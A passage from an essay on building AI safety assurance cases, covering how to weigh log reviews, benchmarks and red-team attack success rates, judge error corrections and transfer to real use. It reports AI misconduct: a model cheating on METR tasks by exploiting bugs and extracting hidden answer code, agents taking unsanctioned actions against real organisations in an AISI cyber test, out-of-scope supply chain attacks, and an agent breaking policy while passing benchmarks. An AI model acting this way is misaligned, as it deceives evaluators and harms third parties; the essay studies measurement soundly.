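In the previous section, the log reviewers reported a pass because 0.15% is below 0.2%. But the probability of the claim "fewer than 0.2%" is only about 60% given the reviews, assuming that every unflagged violation rate is equally likely beforehand and that the rate among flagged conversations stays at 20%. With the same data and assumptions, the probability of "fewer than 0.4%" is about 98%, so the developer can ask whether 0.4% would be acceptable. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) describes the same tradeoff for safety integrity levels, which grade how reliable a safety function must be. Engineers who are 90%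 confident of level 3 might, with further modelling, be 99% confident of something better than level 2.

The worst-case evidence is also hard to weigh because, by Kaur's count, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last reply, has run only one trial. The weight of that trial depends on how differently the campaign would go against a safe and an unsafe system. In one of her illustrative cases, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed campaign favours safety by 9 to 1. If it succeeded against 85% of safe systems too, a failed campaign would favour safety by only 1.5 to 1. The developer in the example knows neither rate, so the claim should go no further than "holds for the attacks tried".

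Suppose a user reports a conversation in which version 3 gave severe instructions, and the classifier hadn't flagged it. The frequency estimate stays at 0.15%, because a complaint has no known probability of selection, and one extra violation in a million conversations would add only 0.0001 percentage points anyway. But the worst-case claim is now false, and the top claim fails with it until the developer has fixed the problem and tested the fix. The developer also knows that the classifier can miss severe output, and should probably add a separate claim about detecting it. The developer has reason to trust the red team's search less too, since it missed something that an ordinary user found.

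An average over the three sources would have barely changed after the incident, even though the incident was the most important thing the developer learned all month. That is the best argument I know of for keeping the evidence separate.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, similarly separates the evidence for an assistant in a clinical research platform. Each category of risk has its own test material, such as known questions for factual accuracy and adversarial prompts for misuse, and the results support separate parts of a safety argument.

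### A ledger that matches evidence to claims

An assurance case can still go wrong if its author attaches evidence to a claim that it doesn't fit. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger to prevent this for agents. Every entry is an obligation with four parts: the deployment (the model with its prompt, documents, tools, permissions and environment), the requirement written as a logical formula, the condition under which a run tests the requirement, and one of three kinds of contract, which specifies what evidence would be enough.

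| Contract | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| Exact | The requirement holds on every run of the deployment, under stated assumptions |
| Suite | A named set of test runs exercised the requirement at least a chosen number of times, without a violation |
| Risk | The probability of a violation is below a set limit, with stated confidence, for a named distribution of runs |

Each piece of evidence is labelled with its deployment, test suite or distribution, type, assumptions and origin. An obligation counts as established only if the labels match and the evidence is of the type the contract requires. If a method in use could decide the obligation but the evidence doesn't establish it, the ledger marks it as addressed but not established and gives the reason, such as a violation, too few relevant runs or a mismatch of scope. If no method in use could decide it, the ledger marks it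 as unaddressed, so readers can distinguish a test that found nothing from the absence of a test.

Huang tried this on 456 recorded runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated telecom customers. The agent, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted each of 114 tasks four times. Huang added the checking methods one at a time.

| Method added | What it checks | Runs flagged so far |
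|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own scoring | Whether the run reached the expected outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Whether the agent followed 20 rules taken from the company's policy | 391 |
| Support checker | Whether what the agent had read justified certain claims and actions | 401 |
| Monitor trained on benchmark results | Whether the run looks likely to fail | 407 |

In 160 of the 225 runs that the benchmark passed, the agent broke at least one rule, not counting a formatting rule that it almost always broke. One rule forbids the agent to restore a phone line after reading that the line's contract has ended. This situation came up in 32 runs, and the agent broke the rule in 30. The benchmark scored 22 of those 30 runs as successes because it checked only outcomes, not how the agent reached them.

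Huang then replayed the 30 forbidden calls through a gate, a program that can refuse a tool call before it runs, and the gate refused all 30. The ledger now has two entries for this rule, which is unmet for the deployment without the gate and established exactly for the deployment with it. The result for the gated deployment assumes that every relevant call passes through the gate and that the gate retains the contract record. An analyst should not combine the gate's perfect record with the ungated system's results on other rules to claim that either system follows the whole policy. There is no evidence on the other 19 rules for the gated system, because nobody let the agent continue after a refusal.

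The rule against moving evidence between deployments is the ledger's most useful feature and also its most burdensome. If the developer of the invented assistant changed one filter in July, the June log reviews and red-team results would no longer establish anything about the product. Developers edit system prompts often, so a strict ledger would be nearly empty most of the time. They would need a separate argument that a given change doesn't matter, perhaps backed by rerunning the benchmark and a sample of the old attacks. That seems a fair requirement, since otherwise they would be assuming the change doesn't matter without writing that down.

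Seven of the 20 rules met the suite contract, and the agent broke each of the other 13 at least once. Even the seven results support only limited conclusions. For example, one rule prohibited more than one tool call in a message, and the agent never broke it in the 456 runs, all of which it applied to. Treating the runs as independent would put the 95% upper bound on the violation rate at 0.66%, but four attempts at the same task tend to resemble each other. Treating each of the 114 tasks as a single observation gives an upper bound of 2.6%. Both bounds apply to the benchmark's tasks, not to real customers.

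No method flagged the remaining 49 runs, but Huang doesn't count them as compliant. In one flagged run, the agent checked the customer's usage first, as the rule required, and read twice that the customer had plenty of data left. It told the customer so, then sold them more. The support checker flagged this run, but a run with a failure that none of the four methods checks for could be among the 49.

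If at most a share u of runs fail the benchmark, and at most a share b pass it but break the policy, then at most u + b break the policy. Without a value for b, even a benchmark failure rate of zero puts no limit on violations. No method in the study supplied a valid value for b in real use, so the ledger lists the overall risk of breaking the policy as unaddressed.

Huang used simple stand-ins for several published methods, and the 20 rules are one reading of one company's policy. The experiment therefore tests the bookkeeping, not the methods' accuracy.

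### Claims tied to live measurements

A structured argument needs new evidence as the system changes. Lee and colleagues describe a pipeline in which one tool brings risk assessments, test results and monitoring data into a versioned safety case, a second lets a regulator or auditor check it, and a registry stores the approved versions. For a system that changes continually, they propose attaching safety performance indicators to the claims. The claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U" depends on those indicators staying within limits that the developer declared in advance. In the invented example, the developer could tie the frequency claim to a monthly random review.

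Lee and colleagues report no live data for their worked case, a pilot for government tenders. Two people normally score each tender, and in the pilot GPT-4o replaced one of them. Nobody knows the correct score of a tender, so the claim is only that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs with the AI reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, against 3.0% for pairs of people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system, and they recommend continuous monitoring of agreement and fairness.

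The evidence for that conclusion is thin. If the rates are shares of the 200 cases, the gap of 0.2 points is less than half a tender. The acceptance limit of 5% was supposed to apply to the difference between the two arrangements, but the analysis compares it with the new arrangement's own rate of 2.8%. Consistent reviews can also be unfair, since two reviewers can both favour the same kind of supplier. The structured format helps here because it puts the broad claim next to the narrow measurement, so a reader can see how far the claim goes beyond what was measured.

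Regulation adds a further step, because broad legal duties have to be turned into claims that a test could settle. Lee and colleagues note that this is difficult, and that jurisdictions emphasise different things, such as capability thresholds, access controls or human oversight.

### Putting a number on confidence

Engineers who want to calculate how much confidence the finished argument deserves can use a Bayesian network, which links propositions through conditional probabilities. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the log reviewers' labels are sound, and gives the claim of fewer than 0.4% violations a probability of 98% if they are and 50% if they aren't. Confidence in the claim is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 93%. *Assurance 2.0* uses such a network to include doubts about a test process and about whatever decides that an output is correct. It adds that the network then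 becomes a claim that must itself be justified.

Subjective logic, a relative of Dempster-Shafer theory, keeps ignorance separate. An opinion about a claim consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r observations for the claim and s against it, the usual conversion is

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

This kind of opinion is easy to apply to the wrong claim. The review of unflagged conversations found 1,999 clean and one violation, which gives a belief of 0.9985 that the next unflagged conversation will be clean. The claim of fewer than 0.2% violations is a different one, and the same review leaves it at about 60%.

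*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a whole argument. The analyst assigns an opinion to every goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and two to every link, one for how far the conclusion follows if the premise holds and one for how far it follows if the premise doesn't. If a claim needs all its sub-claims, the analyst multiplies their opinions. When independent pieces of evidence bear on the same claim, the analyst fuses the opinions, which lowers the uncertainty. The paper's example has three pieces of evidence, and each link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise holds.

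| Opinions on the three pieces of evidence | Belief in the top goal | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete belief | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

The middle row shows that the links reduce belief even when the evidence is perfect. Adding one more intermediate goal at the top, with the same kind of link, would lower belief from 0.86 to 0.82 with no new information about the system. The example also has two goals that are supposed to reinforce each other, but one of them has no evidence, so fusion passes the other's opinion through unchanged. This makes sense if the goal without evidence was only a backup, but a manager who sees just the 0.74 won't know that the backup has no evidence behind it.

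The best-known criticism of such methods is NASA's *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), in which Graydon and Holloway wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results when used by working safety engineers. Proponents rarely ran a controlled experiment or a historical study, and usually offered one example in which the answer looked plausible. Rushby (2017) says they examined 12 proposals. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Graydon and Holloway found that the techniques can give implausible results, and wanted further validation before anyone relied on them to field a critical system. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) had already criticized some methods for not justifying the formulas that carry confidence up through the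 argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby replied that they expect the criticism not to apply to Assurance 2.0. One reason to take the reply seriously is that, according to *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on the approach, an assessor calculates probabilities only after judging the argument sound and doesn't use them for the overall decision. That removes some of the danger but doesn't supply the trials that Graydon and Holloway found missing. The example by Herd and colleagues doesn't supply them either, because they assigned its opinions themselves to illustrate the calculation.

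*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports scepticism among practitioners too. Only one respondent was in favour, having used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful opinions on the inputs. Herd and colleagues concede that adoption is weak, mostly because the methods take a lot of effort and come with little guidance. They also concede that their operators assume independent evidence, an assumption that fails when several metrics rely on the same dataset or model.

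### Does prose hide the weighting?

The obvious objection to a written argument is that reviewers still weigh the evidence, but their weights aren't published as they are in a composite index. Two reviewers could read the same case and reach opposite decisions because one gives the red-team results more weight, and neither would have to say so.

This is a weakness of loose prose, but the developer can fix much of it by stating in advance what each sub-claim needs and how the sub-claims combine. In the invented case, all three have to hold. That rule is itself a strong weighting, since no improvement in frequency can make up for a severe failure, but it is explicit, so anyone who disagrees can challenge it. A structured argument can also bring back the formula it was meant to avoid. One of the templates by Lee and colleagues combines three families of measurements into a composite index of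 marginal risk, so the developer has to defend the weights in that index like any others.

Kaur's work offers a way to expose undeclared weights. Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe system divided by the loss from a needless delay, and let O be the prior odds that the system is unsafe. The developer should release only if the likelihood ratio of the evidence, unsafe to safe, is at most 1/(L × O). If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be at most 0.01. If a safe system fails half as often as an unsafe one, reaching that ratio takes 915 independent prompts without a failure when the unsafe system's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

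The same calculation can also start from a decision and work back to the relative harms it assumes. Suppose a developer starts from even odds between failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, runs 1,000 prompts without a failure, and releases the system. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is about 0.61, so the decision makes sense only if releasing the worse system is at most about 1.6 times as bad as a needless delay. Developers should have to calculate this figure because few would put such an assumption in writing otherwise.

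*Confidence Measures* suggests a more modest use of numbers, which is to add up the doubts. If the developer puts the doubt at 2% for frequency (with the 0.4% limit), 10% for the worst case and 15% for detection, the doubt about all three together is at most 27%, whether or not the errors are independent. These figures help the developer choose what to check next, rather than decide on the release. Detection contributes more than half the doubt, so reading more unflagged conversations is probably a better use of the next week than running the benchmark again.

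Kaur raises the stricter possibility that an assurance case is unsound if it claims more confidence than its sources could jointly supply, because each source has a limit on how far one result can shift the odds. She isn't confident that the idea would work for real safety cases, which mix measurements with qualitative argument, and she hasn't worked out how the limits of different sources would combine.

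## Whether the sources measure the same thing

An assurance case can include results that measure different things, because each result supports its own claim. But averaging, pooling or even comparing the numbers requires knowing what quantity each one estimates, which statisticians call the estimand. For a failure rate, the estimand consists of a population of requests, a definition of failure and a way of counting attempts.

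Chouldechova and colleagues explain the issue with an invented drug trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three years, against 65% on a new one. If the 65% were a two-year survival rate, nobody would accept it as evidence that the new drug was better, however many patients took part. They argue that comparisons of attack success rates often make this mistake.

They set out two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the two estimands would support the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires that each reported rate be a valid measurement of its estimand. The drug comparison with mismatched years fails on coherence, and more data would not fix it. A trial that compared three-year survival in both groups but lost track of the sickest patients in one would fail on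 validity.

To check coherence, an evaluator has to write down the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues propose using a threat model that specifies what counts as a success for the attacker, the distribution the attacker's goals come from, and the conditions of the attack, including the attacker's resources and information. In the running example, all three differ between the benchmark (2%), the red team (30%) and the log (0.15%).

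A benchmark stops measuring the same thing once its questions leak into the training data, so following the same procedure twice doesn't guarantee a valid comparison. Measurements can also be comparable when the procedures differ. For example, an evaluator measuring toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity but different tests in English and French. A benchmark and a log review can likewise use different judges, as long as both judges apply the same definition accurately.

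### Counting by goal or by attempt

The red team in the running example reached 30% of its goals and succeeded in 6% of its attempts. An analyst can't calculate the rate by goal from the rate by attempt without knowing how success varied across goals. If every attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, ten attempts at a goal would reach it with probability 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. The team reached only 30% of its goals because all its successes fell on 12 of them.

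The rate by goal also depends on how long the team keeps trying. This table shows the chance of at least one success when each response independently has the same chance of succeeding.

| Chance per response | 10 responses | 49 responses | 392 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 6% | 46% | 95% | Almost 100% |

The column for 392 responses comes from a real comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues examined an earlier study that tested attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model, and reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a competing one. The study collected 392 responses to each prompt for its own method, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted a success if the judge agreed that it was harmful. It scored the competing method on a single response per prompt. A method with a 1% chance of success per response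 would score 98% under the first procedure and 1% under the second, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 can't show which method is more effective.

They then tested how much of the earlier study's result came from how it counted successes. That study had attributed its high rates to certain settings for how the model chooses its words, such as a high temperature. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 prompts under each setting. The success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2, except at the highest temperatures, while the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily as the settings became more random.

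Settings that make responses more random lower the chance of success on many prompts, but they also raise it on many others from almost zero to slightly above zero. These changes roughly cancel in the average success rate for a single response, but not over 49 responses, because a prompt with a 2% chance per response has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate attacks did better than simply repeating the prompts. They took 160 prompts from another study and, without applying any attack technique, sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attack methods in the original study had scored 88% with a similar number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60% on Llama 2. The five-point gap means little because the two experiments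 used different judges, but repeated sampling alone accounts for a large part of such scores.

A change in the number of red-team attempts could mislead the developer in the running example. If the team made ten attempts at each goal for version 3 and makes twenty for version 4, the rate by goal will probably rise even if the assistant is no weaker. The rate by goal is still the right one for a claim about what a persistent attacker can obtain, provided the developer reports the number of attempts with it. The rate by attempt is more useful for estimating how many harmful replies an output filter would have to catch.

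Teams may also calculate "attack success rate" differently. Suppose a team has three techniques, and each works on a different third of the goals. Its success rate is 100% if it counts a goal as reached when any technique works, but 33% if it reports only the single best technique. Rates for different kinds of harm are also hard to compare, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. A system may look weaker on adult content than on hate speech because the adult-content prompts were harder for it to resist. Chouldechova and colleagues allow an exception when both sets of prompts come from real use, since the comparison then describes how often the system misbehaves in practice.

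### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two rates can have the same estimand and still differ because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. Let p be the true failure rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true and false positive rates. Failures make up a share p of all replies and harmless replies make up 1 − p, so

expected observed rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, systems A and B both fail half the time, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Yet the expected observed failure rate is 0.46 for A and 0.60 for B. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of A's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, while for B it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. Because the judge misses more of A's failures and raises more false alarms on B, B appears to fail more often, even though the judge is equally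 accurate on both.

Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 for A and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 for B, so both equal 0.5.

The correction divides by the difference between TPR and FPR, so when the two are close together, a small error in the observed rate becomes a large error in the corrected rate. With a difference of 0.60, a one-point error becomes 1.7 points. With a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%, it becomes ten points. If the two rates are equal, the judge's labels contain no information about failures and the formula divides by zero.

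It is also unstable when failures are rare, even with a good judge. The classifier in the running example flagged 0.5% of conversations. According to the two log reviews, it catches about 67% of violations and wrongly flags about 0.4% of harmless conversations. The next table keeps the 67% fixed and varies the false positive rate slightly.

| False positive rate used | Corrected share of conversations with a violation |
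|---|---|
| 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.35% | 0.23% |
| 0.40% | 0.15% |
| 0.45% | 0.08% |
| 0.50% | 0% |

An error of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero, and a rate above 0.5% would make it negative. To know the rate to within 0.05 points, the developer would need labels on about 61,000 harmless conversations. Weighting the 2,500 reviewed conversations, as in the section on raw records, gives about as precise an answer for far less work.

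The judge's error rates also have to be measured on outputs from the system being assessed, because they can differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack study in which a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, reversing which model looked safer. The judges in that study also often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models.

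Even if one judge scores all the records, it can make different errors on each source, since red-team transcripts often contain strange text that ordinary conversations don't. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the real successes in the red team's file but wrongly flags 5% of the failed attempts. The observed success rate of 6% per attempt would then correspond to a true rate of 1.2%. A developer should therefore have people label a random sample from each source. Prediction-powered inference can use those labels directly.

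### Test prompts that were not violations

Even a perfect judge doesn't help if the prompts contain no forbidden requests. The repetition experiment used 160 prompts from another study, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Without any attack, models "failed" on between 31% and 52% of the prompts, and on more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the prompts and found that several in the adult content category were harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

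They also checked all ten prompts on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails, without giving it enough detail to do so. A model that refused only the one clear violation would have had a failure rate of 90% without clearly breaking the policy. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category as a weakness in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

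Deciding that a prompt is borderline takes judgement, and another reader might sort the seven differently, which is a reason to publish the written policy along with the prompts. In the running example, a reviewer could read all 20 benchmark failures in an hour or two. If eight of them were acceptable answers to acceptable questions, the failure rate would drop from 2% to 1.2%, assuming the other 980 replies were fine.

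### Scoring and configuration in results from 2026

These problems also affect current models, and evaluators have sometimes published enough detail to show how large the problems are. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

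| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, though the model and the test suite are the same, because the success criterion differs. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as instructed, while counting it as success measures how often the model obtains a passing score by any means. Leaving the attempts out also affects the estimate, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to it. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might get a different spread from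 the same model.

The *ARC-AGI-3* results for GPT-6 Astra show the effect of configuration. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the model must discover. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave scores for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

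| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, were the best results for each harness. They come from different levels of reasoning effort, so the gap between them isn't due to the harness alone. The harness's effect also varies with reasoning effort, so no fixed factor converts one kind of score into the other.

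Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW had published this comparison too. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had already reported in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, that retaining reasoning and compressing conversations greatly improved GPT-5.6 Sol's results. The adapter score better describes a developer's product that uses those features, while the Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

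Safeguards differ even more between tests and products. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, often switches off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous requests and actions. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute does this to measure the most a model can do, and these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses frontier models.

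The report concerns agents that took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a July cyber test with internet access. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left behind. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort.

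AISI later tested for similar behaviour in a simulation. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. The classifiers were off in these tests too. The results are useful for comparing the models' tendencies, but the 29.2% is not comparable with a violation rate from OpenAI's production logs, because in production the safeguards are on and few users ask for anything like this task.

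A perfect score can depend on which runs are counted. In a December test, AISI asked models to take control of part of a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. Its success rate is 100% if that run is left out and 92% if it is counted as a failure. Leaving it out seems right here because the model did not cause the fault, but that reasoning would not apply to a run that stopped because the model had crashed the system.

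The test setup matters more than the twelfth run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off, no security team was responding, and the test network lacked some standard Windows protections. A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had meant to test an attack from outside but instead tested one from a more favourable starting point. The 100% result is valid for the attack that took place but is probably an overestimate for the one AISI intended.

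### Designing tests to be comparable

Arguably, evaluators can prevent most of these mismatches by planning for comparison in advance. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining the measurement goal first, choosing estimands whose comparison would support the intended claim, checking that complying with each prompt would be a violation, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and attack method. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now distinguishes results by harness. AISI plans to run the next version of its network test from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside, so that readers can compare results from the same position.

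The developer in the running example could do much of this for version 4. All three teams would work from one written definition of a violation. The benchmark and the red team would test the assistant with its production system prompt, tools and filters. The red team would make ten attempts at each goal, as before, and record every one, including the failures. People would label a random sample from each source to measure the judge's errors on that source.

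Fixing the goals and the number of attempts mainly hampers the red team. Attackers who must make exactly ten attempts at each of 40 goals will waste effort on hopeless goals and stop early on promising ones, so they will probably find fewer new failures. A sensible compromise is to spend part of the budget on the fixed exercise and let the team search freely with the rest. Failures from the free search can then be reported as a list, without a rate.

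Planning can't remove every difference between the sources. An evaluator may need the safeguards off to learn what a model could do if someone got past them. Running the test both with and without safeguards is then better than looking for a compromise configuration. A shared definition and configuration also won't make the test prompts representative of what users ask.

### Repairing mismatches afterwards

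When nobody planned for comparison, the repairs that remain possible depend on what the developer kept.

| Mismatch | With raw records | With rates only | With verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals or attempts | Recount | Possible if the rates are separate for each goal | Not possible |
| Different definitions of failure | Score the saved outputs again | Possible only if the categories match | Not possible |
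| Judge's errors | Have people label a random sample | Use the formula, if the error rates are known for that system | Allow for them in the likelihood ratio |
| Prompts that are not violations | Remove them and recalculate | Possible if the rates are separate for each prompt | Not possible |
| Different tools, filters or harness | Partly repairable; otherwise run the test again | Needs a test of one system in both configurations | Not possible |

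Raw records are the easiest to repair, but only if they are detailed enough. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because they couldn't answer their questions from the earlier study's saved data. METR could publish three time horizons because it had identified which attempts involved cheating. With only a total score for each task, it could have published only one, without knowing how much cheating had contributed to it.

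A difference in configuration is the hardest mismatch to repair, even with complete transcripts. Suppose the red team in the running example attacked version 3 without its output filter, and the developer now runs the 24 harmful replies through the filter. It blocks 18, which leaves 6 successes in 400 attempts, or 1.5%. But an attacker who had seen those 18 replies blocked would have changed tactics, which would have changed the results of some later attempts, so 1.5% isn't the success rate against the filtered product. The same calculation works much better for a benchmark with one reply per prompt, because there is no next turn for the filter to affect.

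A developer who has only each source's verdict can do almost nothing to correct for differences in what the sources measure. If the red team changes its counting rule or its number of attempts, the developer has to re-estimate the likelihood ratio of the red team's alarm, but can't tell from a bare "fail" that anything has changed.

An outside firm that can't share its transcripts can still send more than a verdict. In the running example, the red team could send a 40-row table of the attempts and successes for each goal, which would let the developer calculate both the 30% and the 6%. If the table also gave the order of the attempts, the developer could work out the rate by goal after five attempts and compare it with the rate from a team that stopped at five.

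## Whether results from chosen tests carry over to real use

Benchmark designers and red teams choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so the failure rate on those inputs doesn't directly show how often users run into failures. The results can still support an estimate of how often that happens if certain conditions hold.

### Reweighting by the shares in real use

The developer divides requests into types, measures the failure rate on each type in the test, and weights each rate by that type's share of real use. With sₜ for the share of type t and fₜ for its failure rate in the test,

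prevalence = Σ sₜfₜ

This is the same kind of sum that corrected the log reviews for uneven sampling, except that the failure rates now come from a test and only the shares come from the log. It gives the right answer under three conditions:

- every type of request that users send also appears in the test;
- within each type, the system fails as often on the test inputs as on real ones;
- the developer knows each type's share of real use.

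Suppose the 1,000 benchmark prompts in the running example fall into three types, and the log contains a fourth type, long role-play conversations, which the benchmark's designers didn't think of. Each real conversation counts as one request, to keep the units the same.

| Type of request | Benchmark failures | Failure rate | Share of real use | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday tasks | 0 of 500 | 0% | 96% | 0% |
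| Health and legal advice | 6 of 300 | 2% | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| Requests for harmful help | 14 of 200 | 7% | 0.5% | 0.035% |
| Long role-play | Not tested | Unknown | 1% | Unknown |

The three tested types together contribute 0.085 percentage points to prevalence. If the assistant fails in 6.5% of role-play conversations, these add another 0.065 percentage points and the true prevalence is 0.15%, which matches the estimate from the log reviews. A developer who ignored the missing type would underestimate prevalence by more than 40%, and a larger benchmark with the same three types wouldn't help. Without any data on role-play, its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so even with exact rates for the other types, the developer could conclude only that prevalence lies between 0.085% and 1.085%.

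The zero for everyday tasks is also a problem. By the 3/n bound, 500 prompts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. That rate would contribute 0.58 points, nearly seven times as much as the other two tested types together. Reducing that possible contribution to 0.01 points would take about 29,000 everyday prompts without a failure. Designers of hard benchmarks leave out everyday prompts because systems rarely fail on them, but those prompts make up most of the traffic.

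Public attack benchmarks may overlap very little with ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public collection of real chats. The average similarity on a word-based measure was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts but 0.057 between benchmark prompts and real queries. The two benchmarks were about as different from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would be weak evidence about ordinary use. Kaur adds that an attack benchmark could still be close to real attack traffic, but she knows of no large public collection of such traffic to check this against.

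### When hard prompts differ from real ones of the same type

The condition of equal failure rates within a type is the hardest to meet, because test designers usually pick the hard cases of each type. Suppose that one in ten real requests for harmful help comes with a convincing cover story, and that the assistant fails on half of those and none of the others. Its real failure rate on this type is 5%. The developer builds a test from requests that an earlier version failed on, all of which contain a cover story. The assistant fails on 50% of them, so the formula gives a contribution of 0.5% × 50% = 0.25%, which is ten times too high.

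If someone has labelled the cover stories, the developer can treat them as a separate type. They occur in 0.05% of conversations, and 0.05% × 50% gives the right figure, 0.025%. But if nobody knows what made those requests hard, no choice of weights will correct the estimate.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, worked out when such transfers are possible in general. They write the formula as

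P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summing over the values of z

P describes the population in the experiment, P* describes the target population, and do(x) means that someone sets x instead of just observing it. In the example, a researcher knows a treatment's effect in one population and wants to know its effect in another with a different age distribution. The researcher weights the experimental effect at each age z by that age's share of the target population. For an AI developer, x would be the version of the system, y a failure and z the type of request.

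The formula requires that, among people of the same age, nothing else that differs between the populations affects the outcome. To check this, the researcher draws a diagram of what causes what and marks every variable whose causes differ between the populations. Small changes to the diagram change the answer:

- If the populations have the same ages and differ only in how well a language test reflects age, the effect carries over unchanged, and reweighting by test scores would introduce an error. A developer could make this mistake if one classifier sorted the benchmark prompts into types and a different one sorted the log.
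- If z is a consequence of x, the weights have to be the shares of z under that x in the target population. Conversation length is a likely case for an assistant, since a new version may keep people talking longer, and the old version's log won't contain the shares that the new version will produce.
- If an unmeasured cause affects both z and the outcome, the effect may be impossible to transfer, however many samples the researcher collects.

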